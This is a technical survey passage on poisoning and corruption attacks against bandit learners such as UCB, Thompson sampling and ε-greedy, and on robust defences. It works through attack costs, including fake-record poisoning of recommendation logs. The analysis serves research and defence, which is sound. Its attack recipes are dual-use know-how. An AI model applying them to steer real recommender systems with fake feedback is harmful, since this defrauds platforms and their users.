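The attacker in the general argument knows the means. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, remove this assumption without requiring the attacker to know the learner's algorithm. Whenever the learner pulls an arm i other than the target, their attacker subtracts

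X̄_i − X̄_K + β(N_i) + β(N_K)

from the reward, or nothing if this is negative. The averages here come from the original rewards. With high probability, the subtracted amount is at least the true gap, so the altered rewards of arm i have a mean no higher than the target's.

Liu and Shroff state that this attack succeeds at logarithmic cost against any algorithm whose regret is O(log T) with high probability. I doubt that the logarithmic cost follows, because the regret guarantee applies to arms with fixed means, whereas this attack produces rewards whose mean drifts upwards as β(N_i) shrinks. Under UCB, ignoring noise, the altered average of arm i after N pulls is about 2β(N), or roughly σ√(16 log N / N), below the target's. The learner's bonus is σ√(9 log t / N), which shrinks at nearly the same rate. The pulls stop only when 16 log N reaches 9 log T, so N grows roughly like T^(9/16). This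 is still a vanishing share of the rounds, so the attack works, but its cost is more than logarithmic. Subtracting a further fixed amount each time, as the oracle attack does, would prevent this.

Their simulations are consistent with this. They ran 100 trials of 100,000 rounds for each of several gaps, using two normal arms with σ = 0.1. The universal attack required slightly more reward manipulation than Jun and colleagues' specialized attack against ε-greedy, and much more than their specialized attack against UCB. It also required more against UCB than against ε-greedy or Thompson sampling. Liu and Shroff attribute this to UCB continuing to explore while the other two quickly settle on the apparent best arm. UCB was thus the hardest of the three to manipulate when the attack did not exploit its bonus, which counts against blaming optimism.

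The same paper has a result that points the other way. Liu and Shroff consider a learner that updates its algorithm in batches, such as a news site that records clicks all day and updates at night. The attacker changes the stored rewards just before the update to make the learner pull the target in the next round. For UCB and ε-greedy, finding the smallest change is a quadratic optimization problem with linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. They tested this on 1,000 random problems with five arms and 1,000 recorded rounds. The attack succeeded every time, and the changes were below 10% of the size of the rewards for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB, with size measured by the square root of the sum of squares.

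UCB takes the least manipulation to mislead here, probably because its indices stay close together in normal operation. An inferior arm is never far from being the next choice, so a small change is enough to make UCB pick it. But this attack only has to control the choice in a single round, so it is weak evidence about which algorithm an attacker can mislead for a whole run.

### Why inflating a bad arm fails

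Feng and colleagues study a kind of manipulation that these algorithms withstand. Each arm is a self-interested party that wants as many pulls as possible, such as a restaurant on a recommendation site that offers discounts to get better ratings. Arm i can change its own reward, but not the other arms' rewards, whenever the learner pulls it. The absolute changes over the whole run can total at most B_i. The best arm does not change its rewards.

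In this setting Δ_i is again the best arm's mean minus arm i's. For UCB with a width of 3σ√(log T / N_i), or the version with log t, Feng and colleagues prove that

R(T) ≤ Σ_{i: Δ_i > 0} [ max{ 3B_i, 81σ²(log T)/Δ_i } + 1 + 3Δ_i ].

This holds for any manipulation strategy, including one that reacts to past rewards. With fixed gaps, the regret is therefore of order max{B, K log T}, where B is the sum of the budgets, so it is sublinear in T whenever B is.

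The proof follows the usual one for UCB, but divides the gap into thirds instead of halves. Once arm i has had 3B_i/Δ_i pulls, manipulation can raise its average by at most B_i/N_i ≤ Δ_i/3. Once it has had 81σ²(log T)/Δ_i² pulls, its width is at most Δ_i/3. After both numbers of pulls, its index can reach the best arm's mean only if noise adds another Δ_i/3, which is at least a full width. The best arm's index falls below its true mean only if its honest average is a full width too low. Both events are rare, so arm i receives few further pulls.

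UCB recovers from an inflated reward because it pulls the inflated arm more often, and the new rewards bring that arm's average back down. In the earlier example of two normal arms with means 0.1 and 0, σ = 0.1 and ten million rounds, an attacker who takes 1.9 off one reward of the better arm raises the regret to about a million. If the worse arm instead adds 1.9 to its own first reward, setting the two indices equal gives about 181 pulls of that arm rather than 145, so the regret rises from about 15 to about 18.

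Feng and colleagues prove that the best strategy for an arm facing UCB with log T in the width is to use its whole budget on its first pull, whatever the other arms do. This holds even though the many pulls that a large early boost brings also shrink the arm's bonus and dilute the boost, while the other arms still have wide bonuses. If rewards have an upper limit, the arm should instead raise every reward to the limit until its budget runs out.

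When all arms spend their budgets immediately, the regret is at least

Δ_min · Σ_{i: Δ_i > 0} B_i/(2Δ_i) − O((log T)/Δ_min),

where Δ_min is the smallest positive gap. With two arms and a large budget, the regret therefore lies between about B/2 and 3B, so the linear dependence on the budget is real. If the gaps are very different, the lower bound can be far below the upper one.

Feng and colleagues prove similar upper bounds for ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, with budget terms of 3B_i and 6B_i respectively, and the same lower bound when arms spend their whole budget on their first pull. They leave open whether that is the arms' best strategy against these two algorithms. It would be surprising if the best strategy were very different, but the algorithms' random choices make the game between the arms hard to analyse.

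They also simulated three normal arms with means 5, 8 and 10 and σ = 1, over 10,000 rounds and 100 trials. The two weaker arms each had a budget of 0, 10 or 100. With budgets of 0 or 10, most of the regret came from the ordinary log t growth. With 100, the regret rose quickly at first and then flattened once the learner had diluted the false rewards. The final regret grew roughly linearly with the total budget for all three algorithms, as the theorem predicts, and Thompson sampling did best. Giving the best arm a budget too made little difference, because it receives so many pulls that any boost soon becomes negligible. These were easy problems, since the gaps of 2 and 5 are large compared with the noise.

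The upper bound also covers a single attacker who controls every arm except the best one and can lower rewards as well as raise them. Feng and colleagues note that it extends to cases where manipulation can only raise the best arm's rewards. This applies when a company pays users to try less popular options. Those users tend to report higher ratings than they otherwise would, but this upward bias does little harm if its total is small.

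*Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) objects that this line of work assumes a bounded budget. The objection is fair, since a restaurant that can afford a discount for every customer has a budget proportional to T, and the theorem then permits linear regret. *MESHA* (2026) describes later work in which arms pay for each change, and in which UCB still performs well and gives arms a reason to behave sensibly. It also describes an earlier model in which arms keep part of each reward, so the best arm can look worse than it is and the learner can suffer linear regret.

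### Rare retesting

The manipulations that succeed cheaply all lower the best arm's average, so that the learner stops collecting the rewards that would reveal its mistake.

Any algorithm with logarithmic regret is vulnerable, whether or not it is optimistic. When its data show an arm to be worse by a fixed amount, it can pull that arm only about log T times, since the arm may really be worse. Retesting the arm much more often would protect the algorithm from an attacker but would add to its regret when the same data come from unmanipulated rewards.

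The algorithm still determines how much the attacker can save. An ε-greedy learner retests on a schedule that ignores its data, so the attacker must pay Δ for every random pull. With two arms, the total is about the regret R that random exploration causes in the absence of an attack. UCB and Thompson sampling decide when to retest from the arm's average and pull count, so one large reduction can postpone the next retest beyond the horizon. For UCB with a width of √(ρ log t / N_i), the attacker needs about Δ + √(ρ log T), and the long-run regret without an attack is R = ρ(log T)/Δ. The attack cost is therefore about

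Δ + √(Δ·R),

compared with about R for ε-greedy. Thompson sampling with draws scaled to the noise follows the same formula, so the saving comes from letting the data set the retesting schedule, and UCB's determinism merely lets the attacker calculate the date exactly.

A larger bonus forces the attacker to change the rewards by more in total, but that total grows only as the square root of the regret. Quadrupling ρ quadruples the regret on unmanipulated rewards and at most doubles the total change the attack needs.

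Zeng and colleagues (2025) rely on the same property. They define a class of "suppression-bounded" algorithms, which explore an arm only a limited number of times while its average stays well below the target's. The class includes UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, and their attacks work on every algorithm in it with a total attack cost that grows more slowly than T.

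## What can an attacker do with only fake, bounded feedback?

The attacks so far assume that the attacker can change any genuine reward by any amount. Zeng and colleagues (2025) reject this model because real attackers usually have to work through fake accounts, for example on a restaurant app. They also point out that the model is too restrictive in one respect, because it lets the attacker alter only the reward of the arm the learner has just pulled, whereas a fake account can rate any restaurant at any time.

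### The cost of a limited reward range

Bounding the fake rewards is enough to make UCB harder to steer. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) still lets the attacker rewrite rewards, but only to values between 0 and 1. It proves that UCB with a width of √(8 log t / N_i) then pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it receives, once t is large enough (about 13,000 rounds for two arms). An arm with fewer pulls than that has a bonus above 2.8 and an average of at least 0, so its index is above 2.8. An arm with many pulls has an index of at most slightly above 1, so the learner goes back to the neglected arm.

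The attacker therefore can no longer make one huge early reduction to a reward. Rangi and colleagues prove that, with bounded rewards, UCB's regret stays sublinear if the attacker's changes total at most (log T)^(1−ε) for some fixed ε > 0. Attacks whose changes total on the order of √(log T) thus work only when rewards are unbounded.

An attacker can keep the total change to order log T by replacing every reward from the other arms with 0. Against UCB, the total is of order (K − 1)(log T)/μ_K², where μ_K is the target's mean. In the running example, with means 0.6 and 0.5 and a million rounds, suppose the learner uses width 3σ√(log t / N_i) with σ = 1/2. Ignoring noise, it pulls the better arm about 124 times before that arm's bonus falls below the target's mean of 0.5. The attacker removes 0.6 on average each time, for a total of about 75. Without limits on the rewards, subtracting about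 5.7 from the first reward would have been enough.

### Adding records instead of changing them

In the model of Zeng and colleagues, the attacker cannot change genuine rewards and can only add fake records, each consisting of an arm and a reward within the valid range. The learner treats a fake record like a real pull, so it updates the arm's average, adds one to its pull count and advances the round counter. The attack cost has two measures, which are the number of fake records and the sum of the distances between each fake reward and its arm's true mean. A successful attack must steer the learner to the target arm while keeping the growth of both measures slower than T.

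A fake bad rating lowers an arm's average, and it narrows the arm's confidence width because the learner counts it as another pull. Both effects lower the arm's index. Once the average is clearly below the target's, UCB does not pull the arm for a time that grows exponentially with the number of records, following the same waiting-time formula as before.

The number of records follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an arm has N genuine pulls with average X̄_i, the lowest valid reward is r_min, and the attacker wants to bring the average down to a level ℓ. Each fake record of r_min pulls the total down by ℓ − r_min relative to that level, so the attacker needs

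n = N · (X̄_i − ℓ) / (ℓ − r_min)

of them. In the attack that Zeng and colleagues analyse, the attacker waits until the arm has a number of pulls proportional to log T, then adds all n records at once. The total is therefore of order log T for each arm other than the target, which agrees with the lower bound for limited rewards.

An attacker who waits needs more fake zeros, because n grows with N. The table shows how many fake zeros keep the algorithm from choosing the better arm of the running example until round one million, ignoring noise.

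| Genuine pulls of the better arm before the attack | Fake zeros needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 126 |
| 500 | 440 |
| 10,000 | 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 24,000 |

An attacker who acts at the start needs 126 fake zeros to make the learner lose almost 100,000.

With an error probability of 5% and ten arms, the theorem behind this attack requires the target's mean to be at least eleven noise scales above the lowest valid reward. No target satisfies this when rewards are clicks, worth 0 or 1, and σ = 1/2. Zeng and colleagues note that it is enough for the target's average, minus an allowance for noise, to be above the lowest valid reward when the attacker adds the records. A target with click rewards can meet this weaker condition if it already has enough pulls for its average to be reliable. But no version of the attack works if the target's mean equals the lowest valid reward, since the attacker can't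 push the other arms below it.

Against ε-greedy, the attacker has to add enough bad records in advance to outweigh the genuine rewards from all the later random pulls.

### Ten films and a million rounds

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on UCB with data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that publishes its users' ratings. Ten films were the arms, and the simulation drew each reward from the film's actual ratings. Over 20 runs of a million rounds each, the learner chose the target film in 99.68% of rounds. When the simulation added the same fake records at random times, the learner chose the target film in 0.02% of rounds.

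The likely reason is the one in the table above. A record added at a random time usually arrives after a popular film has collected many genuine ratings, so it has almost no weight. The comparison shows that timing matters a lot, but random timing is a weak baseline, because adding all the records at the beginning would probably have worked much better.

A second simulation, with Thompson sampling, is a less convincing test of bounded feedback. Ten arms had means from 0.45 to 0.9 and σ = 0.05, and the learner chose the worst arm, which was the target, in 99.99% of a million rounds after an average of about 18 fake records. Because the algorithm uses a fixed variance of 1, the published formula requires the other arms' averages to fall more than 2 below the target's, so the fake rewards must be lower than about −1.7. The simulation allowed such values, although nearly all the genuine rewards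 were between 0.3 and 1.1.

### Poisoning the log before the learner starts

Many systems load a log of past interactions, so the learner begins with an average and a pull count for every arm. In *Beyond Reward Suppression* (October 2026), Zeng and colleagues study an attacker who can add fake records to this log but can do nothing once the learner is running. The attacker sees the genuine log and knows the learner's algorithm, the horizon and the valid range. The attack cost is the number of fake records. In the strictest version, the attack succeeds only if the learner pulls the target in every round.

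When ratings are bounded, an attacker may need to give the target fake high ratings if its mean is close to r_min. This is never necessary when the attacker can push the other arms arbitrarily low. A competitor's average can't go below r_min, so its bonus has to be smaller than h, the height of the target's average above r_min. For UCB with width 3σ√(log t / N_i), each competitor then needs about 9σ²(log T)/h² records. If h is tiny, this number is very large, and the attacker has to raise h with fake top ratings for the target.

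Genuine data dilute those ratings. A successful attack makes the learner pull the target in nearly every round, so by the end the log contains almost T genuine rewards that average close to r_min. If R is the width of the valid range, n fake top ratings among T records raise the average by only about nR/T. Keeping the target's average at height h until the last round therefore takes about T·h/R fake ratings. The total number of fake records, for the target and the K − 1 competitors, is about

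T·h/R + 9σ²(K − 1)(log T)/h².

The first term rises with h and the second falls, so their sum is smallest at an intermediate value, h = (18Rσ²(K − 1)(log T)/T)^(1/3), where it is of order T^(2/3)·(K log T)^(1/3). Zeng and colleagues prove that no attack of this kind can improve on this, even by a constant factor, when the target's mean is close enough to r_min.

An attack uses the fewest fake records when two thirds of them are favorable ones for the target. Raising h by 1% adds 1% to the target's records and cuts the competitors' records by 2%, so the total is smallest when the target has twice as many records as the competitors. Zeng and colleagues prove that any attack using close to the minimum number of records must divide them this way. If the attacker tolerates some pulls of other arms, a fixed share of the records must still go to the target.

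For ten arms, a million rounds and clicks with σ = 1/2, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records: 82,000 clicks for the target and 4,600 non-clicks for each competitor. That is an eighth of all the records the learner sees. The number of fake records grows sublinearly with the number of rounds, but their share takes a billion rounds to fall to 1.4%.

The attack needs far fewer fake records when the target's mean is well above r_min. The attacker doesn't have to fake good feedback for the target, and the number of records is of order K log T, or about 1,100 in the same example if the target's mean is 0.5. However, the attacker has to know that the mean is that high. The attack that Zeng and colleagues construct uses only a high-confidence lower bound on the mean, computed from the genuine log. With clicks, ten arms and five genuine records per arm, that bound is always zero, so the attacker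 needs 124,000 fake records even for a target with a mean of 0.5. It would take around 600 genuine records of the target to show that such a mean is at least 0.25.

The same method works against Thompson sampling with the same division of records. Against ε-greedy, half of the records go to the target, and the total is of order √(T·K·log T) if the exploration probability falls like 1/t. With ten arms, a million rounds and an exploration probability of min{1, 10/t}, the total is about 31,000, assuming that the attacker writes the whole log. UCB is harder to mislead than ε-greedy here, though it is easier to mislead when rewards are unbounded. Because of UCB's bonus, the attacker must either add many records for each competitor or raise the target's average.

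Zeng and colleagues also tested this on MovieLens, counting a rating of at least four stars as a success. Their target was *Glitter*, the film with the lowest positive success rate (11 out of 669), and its competitors were the most-rated films. After the attack, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round of every run. For comparison, they simulated an attacker who sets every competitor's reward to 0 while the learner is running. With ten films and a million rounds, the learner still chose other films in nearly half the rounds. The theory predicts this because, with a target mean of 0.016, each competitor must receive about 115,000 zeros before its bonus is small enough.

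### Evidence from real platforms

The evidence for these attacks consists of theorems and simulations. MovieLens data makes the film ratings realistic, but none of the attacks was tested on a real platform. The simulated learners accept every record as genuine and never filter or audit their data. To attack a running learner, the attacker must also know each arm's current average and pull count, which a review site may display but which are normally kept private in an advertising system.

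Manipulation of recommendation systems is well documented. Zeng and colleagues cite research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes fraudsters who create fake clicks that link a poor product to a popular one, so that the system recommends them together. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* reports similar attacks, using fake visits, tested on live services including YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. These systems learn which items people view together and are not bandits. The results therefore show that outsiders can feed false data to large platforms, but not that UCB would respond as the theorems predict.

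No one appears to have published a case of an attacker steering a deployed bandit algorithm with false rewards. But such algorithms learn from signals that fraudsters know how to fake. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026), for instance, describes a contextual bandit that arranges recommendation modules on a live shopping site and learns mainly from clicks. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because companies have little reason to publicise a successful attack and the victim of a good one might not notice it.

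## Can a learner be protected, and what does protection cost?

A learner can defend itself by choosing arms partly at random, widening its confidence intervals to allow for manipulation, continuing to explore arms that look bad, or checking some rewards against a trusted source. How well these defences work depends on when the adversary acts and on whether the learner knows the budget C, the maximum total amount by which the adversary can change the rewards. From here on, Δ_i is again the best arm's mean minus arm i's mean.

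### Before or after the pull

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the corruption model, motivated by click fraud and fake reviews. In each round, the learner first sets a probability for each arm. Every arm then generates a reward, and the adversary, who sees all these rewards and the learner's past pulls, may change any of them. The learner draws its arm after these changes. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, and C limits the sum over all rounds.

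An attacker changes the reward after seeing which arm the learner chose, while a corrupting adversary must act before the choice. This difference matters when the learner chooses at random. If the learner retests a bad-looking arm in a random 1% of rounds, a corrupting adversary has to lower that arm's reward in every round, so its total reduction is about 100 times what the learner sees. An attacker lowers the reward only when the arm is tested, so the learner sees the whole reduction. UCB chooses deterministically, so it has no such protection even against corruption.

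Randomness can even help an attacker. Many randomized algorithms divide each observed reward by the probability of pulling that arm, to correct for how rarely they sample it, so a reward seen with probability 1% counts 100 times. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) explains that this weight is harmless when the attacker changes the reward before the pull, because the learner sees the change only 1% of the time and the two factors cancel on average. But an attacker who sees the pull first can save the whole budget for the rare pulls, where each unit counts 100 times.

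### Random layers and second chances

Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, a close relative of UCB. It pulls all remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another arm's. An adversary who corrupts on the order of log T early rounds can make it drop the best arm.

One remedy is to run two copies of the algorithm, one slow and one fast. If the total corruption is at most C, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C in each round and the fast copy otherwise. The expected corruption that reaches the slow copy is then at most 1, so slightly wider confidence intervals are enough to protect it. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. The fast copy keeps regret low if there is no corruption, and the slow copy corrects the fast copy's mistakes if there is.

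If the learner doesn't know C, it runs about log T copies, or layers, and uses layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). With C = 64, layer 6 and every slower layer see at most one unit of corruption each in expectation. When a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it as well. Layer 6 may therefore have to rule out an inferior arm by itself, which takes about 64 times as many rounds as usual because the learner uses that layer in only one round out of 64. Corruption thus multiplies the regret. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

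Σ_{i: Δ_i > 0} [ (KC·log(KT/δ) + log T) / Δ_i ] · log(KT/δ).

In the running example, with means 0.6 and 0.5, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, each unit of corruption adds about 6,000 to this regret bound, before constant factors.

The layers do little against an attacker. Once the fast layers have dropped the best arm, every later pull of that arm comes from a slower layer, and the attacker has to falsify the rewards from only those few pulls.

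Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, proposed an algorithm that never drops an arm. They named it BARBAR, for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in epochs of increasing length. At the end of each epoch it estimates every arm's gap from that epoch's rewards alone, and in the next epoch it pulls each arm, in random order, a number of times proportional to one over the square of the estimated gap. A bad-looking arm always gets another chance, and the effect of a corrupted epoch fades quickly. Corruption now adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. With high probability, the regret is at most of order

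KC + Σ_{i: Δ_i > 0} [ (log T)/Δ_i ] · log( (K/δ)·log T ).

If C is at most of order √(T/K), the corruption adds no more than about √(KT), which the hardest uncorrupted problems cause anyway.

However, BARBAR's published constants make it impractical. It pulls each arm 1024·log(8K·log₂(T)/δ) times in the first epoch, or about 9,000 times in the running example. It cannot act on a gap as small as 0.1 until its fifth epoch, which starts after round 1.5 million. Over the example's million rounds, it would therefore pull both arms equally often and incur a regret of about 50,000, even with no adversary. A user would need much smaller constants, which the proof does not cover.

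Gupta and colleagues left open whether the factor K in KC was necessary. The factor arises because the adversary can make many arms look good in one epoch, which lengthens the next. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, fix the epoch lengths in advance and give all leftover pulls to the arm that looked best. Their algorithm's regret is of order C + Σ (log² T)/Δ_i, plus a term that does not grow with T. *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) also removes the factor K, both for single learners and for groups that share their data.

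Regret has to grow in proportion to C, even if the learner knows C. Lykouris and colleagues consider one arm that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. The adversary changes the better arm's reward to 0 in the first C rounds. The arms then look identical, so the learner can only guess, and its regret from those rounds is C/2 on average.

*Tsallis-INF* (2018) gives an algorithm with regret of order Σ (log T)/Δ_i + √(C·Σ (log T)/Δ_i) if there is a single best arm. This seems to beat the limit because it measures regret with the altered rewards instead of the original ones. In the example, both arms have altered reward 0 in the first C rounds, so the learner loses nothing in those rounds. Hu and Chen note that converting one measure into the other can add an amount of order C. The original rewards are the better measure for click fraud, since a fake click brings the advertiser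 nothing.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) proves a lower bound for the square-root term, using two actions that are exact opposites, so that trying either one is equally informative about both. Once C and T are large enough for the gap Δ, any learner's regret is at least min{√T, √(C/Δ)}/16 on one of two such problems.

These methods also differ in computing time. Tsallis-INF and related algorithms solve a small optimization problem in every round. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) describes an algorithm that, like BARBAR, needs only a few additions and multiplications per arm.

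### Attacks with a known budget

Against an attacker, the learner can plan for the worst case. If the changes total at most C, the average of an arm with N pulls is off by at most C/N, whichever rewards the attacker altered. The learner can therefore add C/N to the confidence width. Lykouris and colleagues proposed this for corruption, and Wang and colleagues use it for attacks as well in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. Their width for rewards between 0 and 1 is

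√( log(2KT/δ) / N ) + C/N.

With C = 20 and N = 100, the extra term is 20/100 = 0.2. For two arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, the ordinary term is 0.43, so the full width is 0.63, and an arm with an average of 0.5 could have any mean between 0 and 1. After 10,000 pulls, the extra term is 0.002 and the ordinary one is 0.043. Allowing for an attack matters most in the early rounds, when an attacker can mislead UCB with the smallest changes to rewards. In the simulation by Jun and colleagues, the single altered reward lowered the better arm's average by about 0.95. A learner that allowed for C = 2 would have added 1 to that arm's width, which is more than the drop.

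The algorithm pulls all remaining arms equally often. It drops an arm only when the arm's average is more than two full widths below the highest average, which is when the widened intervals no longer overlap. In the running example, ignoring noise, it drops the worse arm after about 7,300 pulls of each arm with C = 0 and after about 8,100 with C = 20. The 800 extra pulls lose about 80 in reward, whether or not anyone attacks.

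Wang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order

Σ_{i: Δ_i > 0} (log T)/Δ_i + KC.

The second term does not depend on the gaps because C/N falls below a fixed fraction of Δ_i after a number of pulls proportional to C/Δ_i, and each of those pulls adds Δ_i to the regret. The arm therefore contributes regret of order C, however small its gap. The original theorem of Lykouris and colleagues has C/Δ_i in place of C, although they remark later in the paper that the gap can be removed.

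This bound is the best possible up to constants, because an attacker can make any algorithm lose an amount of order KC. Wang and colleagues take this lower bound from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020). To see where K comes from, suppose one of K arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. The attacker changes the good arm's reward to 0 the first C times the learner pulls it. The learner sees only zeros until it has pulled the good arm more than C times, and it cannot tell which arm that is. On average it wastes at least about (K − 1)C/2 pulls on the others. With ten arms and C = 20, that is 90 pulls. To do the same, a corrupting adversary would have to alter the good arm's reward in every round and would run out of budget after 20 rounds.

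The guarantee depends on the learner setting C high enough. If the attacker's total manipulation exceeds C, the regret can be linear. If C is far too high, the learner incurs extra regret for protection it doesn't need, and once KC reaches T the bound is useless.

Knowing C helps in other settings too. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, change the distributions from which Thompson sampling draws to reduce an attacker's influence, and prove near-optimal regret with and without knowledge of the budget. Di and Gu study linear bandits with d features and a reward vector that may change in every round. With known C, their algorithm has regret of order √(dT·log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors, so the regret added by the attack scales with d instead of K.

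Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, limit the share of false rewards instead of their total size. Each reward has a known probability ε, below 1/2, of being replaced by an arbitrary value. The learner uses medians, which a few extreme values barely move. For normal rewards with known variance σ², its regret is logarithmic and matches the lower bound exactly in the long run. But if one reward in ten is false, their condition implies that no algorithm can separate two arms whose means differ by less than about 0.28σ. They also prove that a learner without an upper limit on ε cannot construct valid confidence intervals. The model does not cover an attacker who alters every early reward of the best arm, because it assumes that false rewards occur at random.

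### Attacks with an unknown budget

In practice, a learner rarely knows the attacker's budget. Any defence is then subject to the theorem that an attacker can force linear regret with a budget of about the size of the learner's regret without an attack. The learner can therefore withstand only attacks with budgets smaller than that regret, up to constants.

The attack that makes means of 0.6 and 0.5 look like 0.4 and 0.5 uses an average of 0.2 of its budget on each pull of the better arm, so a budget of 1,000 lasts for 5,000 pulls. To outlast it, the learner has to pull that arm more than 5,000 times although it looks worse. The learner can't distinguish this attack from a problem with no attacker and true means of 0.4 and 0.5, so it pulls the worse arm just as often there and loses about 500 in expected reward, roughly twice as much as UCB1. A learner that can outlast a budget of 10,000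 loses at least 5,000 on the same problem.

This is why no algorithm can keep a regret bound that is polynomial in log T and C. With regret that low on honest rewards, it would explore too little to exhaust even a small manipulation budget. A learner that doesn't know C therefore has to give up logarithmic regret on honest rewards to get a guarantee that degrades gradually as manipulation increases.

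Wang and colleagues quantify the tradeoff between regret without an attack and robustness to one. Suppose an algorithm's regret is at most of order T^α + C^β, where C is the attack budget and α is between 1/2 and 1. Without an attack, its regret is at most of order T^α, so an attacker with a budget of that order can force regret of order T. The bound therefore requires (T^α)^β to be at least T, which means β ≥ 1/α. Raising α from 1/2 to 2/3 lowers the minimum dependence on the budget from C² to C^1.5, but it raises the bound on regret without an attack from order T^(1/2) to order T^(2/3).

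Their phase-based algorithm reaches the point α = 1/2, with regret of order √(KT) + KC² up to logarithmic factors. It runs in phases of doubling length and widens its confidence intervals to allow for an attack budget that starts at √(T/K) at most and later halves from phase to phase. When this allowance falls below the true C, the learner may drop the best arm. By then each remaining arm gets about T/C pulls per phase, so the attacker can shift an average by only about C²/T. An arm that survives in place of the best one is worse by about that much, which adds up to about C² over T rounds.

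Another algorithm runs about log T copies of the known-budget method, each with a different assumed budget, and uses a second bandit algorithm to learn which copy to use. Its regret is of order KC√T or √(KC)·T^(2/3), depending on the second algorithm. The table compares bounds for two arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Budget C | Known C: √(KT) + KC | Unknown C, phases: √(KT) + KC² | Unknown C, copies: √(KC)·T^(2/3) |
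|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 45,000 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 21,000 | 141,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,400 | No guarantee | 447,000 |

The phases work better until the attack budget reaches a few hundred, after which the copies do. At C = 1,000, knowing the budget reduces the bound by a factor of more than 100.

The same limit applies to linear bandits. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* shows that an algorithm with the best possible regret on honest rewards cannot keep its regret sublinear, up to logarithmic factors, once C is of order √T. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) reports that the limit still holds for a wider class of reward models, although its own bound for known C remains sublinear at that budget. Under corruption, not knowing C does much less harm, since BARBAR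 and its successors lose only logarithmic factors. It still does some harm in a related problem, where a seller sets a price for each customer. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves that a seller who doesn't know C cannot have certain high-probability guarantees that would keep regret below order log² T without corruption.

Wang and colleagues tested their algorithms on ten Bernoulli arms with means from 0.9 to 0.45, in runs of 200,000 rounds. The attacker followed the strategy of Jun and colleagues until a budget of 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000 ran out. When the learner knew the budget, the widened intervals kept the regret sublinear at every budget, while UCB and the two-copy algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues did badly. When the learner didn't know the budget, the layered algorithm did well without an attack, did poorly at 6,000 and failed at 9,000,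 where only the algorithms that choose among copies still had sublinear regret.

These results are better than the theory guarantees. With a budget of 9,000, the term KC is 90,000, which is as much as the learner would lose by pulling the worst arm in every round. The attack was also designed for UCB, and one tailored to the new algorithms would probably do more damage.

### Settling for a share of the best reward

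Zuo gives up sublinear regret and instead aims for a total reward of at least (1 − ε) times what the best arm would have yielded, minus a term sublinear in T, under every attack whose budget is also sublinear in T. Both the real and the altered rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

One of his two algorithms is ε-greedy with a constant ε, which pulls each arm other than the current leader with probability ε/K and otherwise pulls the leader. This constant exploration causes linear regret, which makes the algorithm unattractive when rewards are unaltered, but it also protects the learner from manipulation. The learner keeps pulling the best arm in a fixed share of rounds, and the attacker has to alter the reward each time, so any budget of smaller order than T eventually runs out and the true rewards then outweigh the false ones.

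His other algorithm, the quantal response, uses a model of imperfect human choice from behavioural economics. The probability of pulling an arm falls exponentially as its average drops further below the leader's. This wastes fewer pulls on bad arms, but an attacker who pushes the best arm's average far down also makes retests of that arm rarer.

Zuo simulated both with two Bernoulli arms of means 0.5 and 0.2, over 100,000 rounds. The attacker had a budget of 1,000 and changed every reward of 1 from the better arm to 0. With more exploration, the learner found the better arm sooner but lost more reward afterwards.

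A rough calculation with ε = 0.1 shows how long recovery can take. The constant-probability rule pulls the better arm in 5% of rounds while it looks worse, so the budget lasts for about 2,000 of these pulls, or 40,000 rounds. The learner then needs about 1,300 uncorrupted pulls, or another 27,000 rounds, to raise the arm's average above 0.2. Over the whole run it earns about 61% of the best possible reward, not the guaranteed 90%, because the guarantee leaves out losses that grow more slowly than T. Over ten million rounds with the same budget, it would earn about 97%.

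Zuo justifies the weaker goal by saying that sublinear regret is impossible against an attacker. That is true only if the learner must withstand every budget that grows more slowly than T. The algorithms of Wang and colleagues have sublinear regret against smaller budgets.

### Checking some of the rewards

The defences described so far work with whatever data the learner receives. Rangi and colleagues also let the learner pay to check the reward in any round, for example through an audit or a secure connection, and see its original value. The attacker may have an unlimited budget but cannot interfere with the checks.

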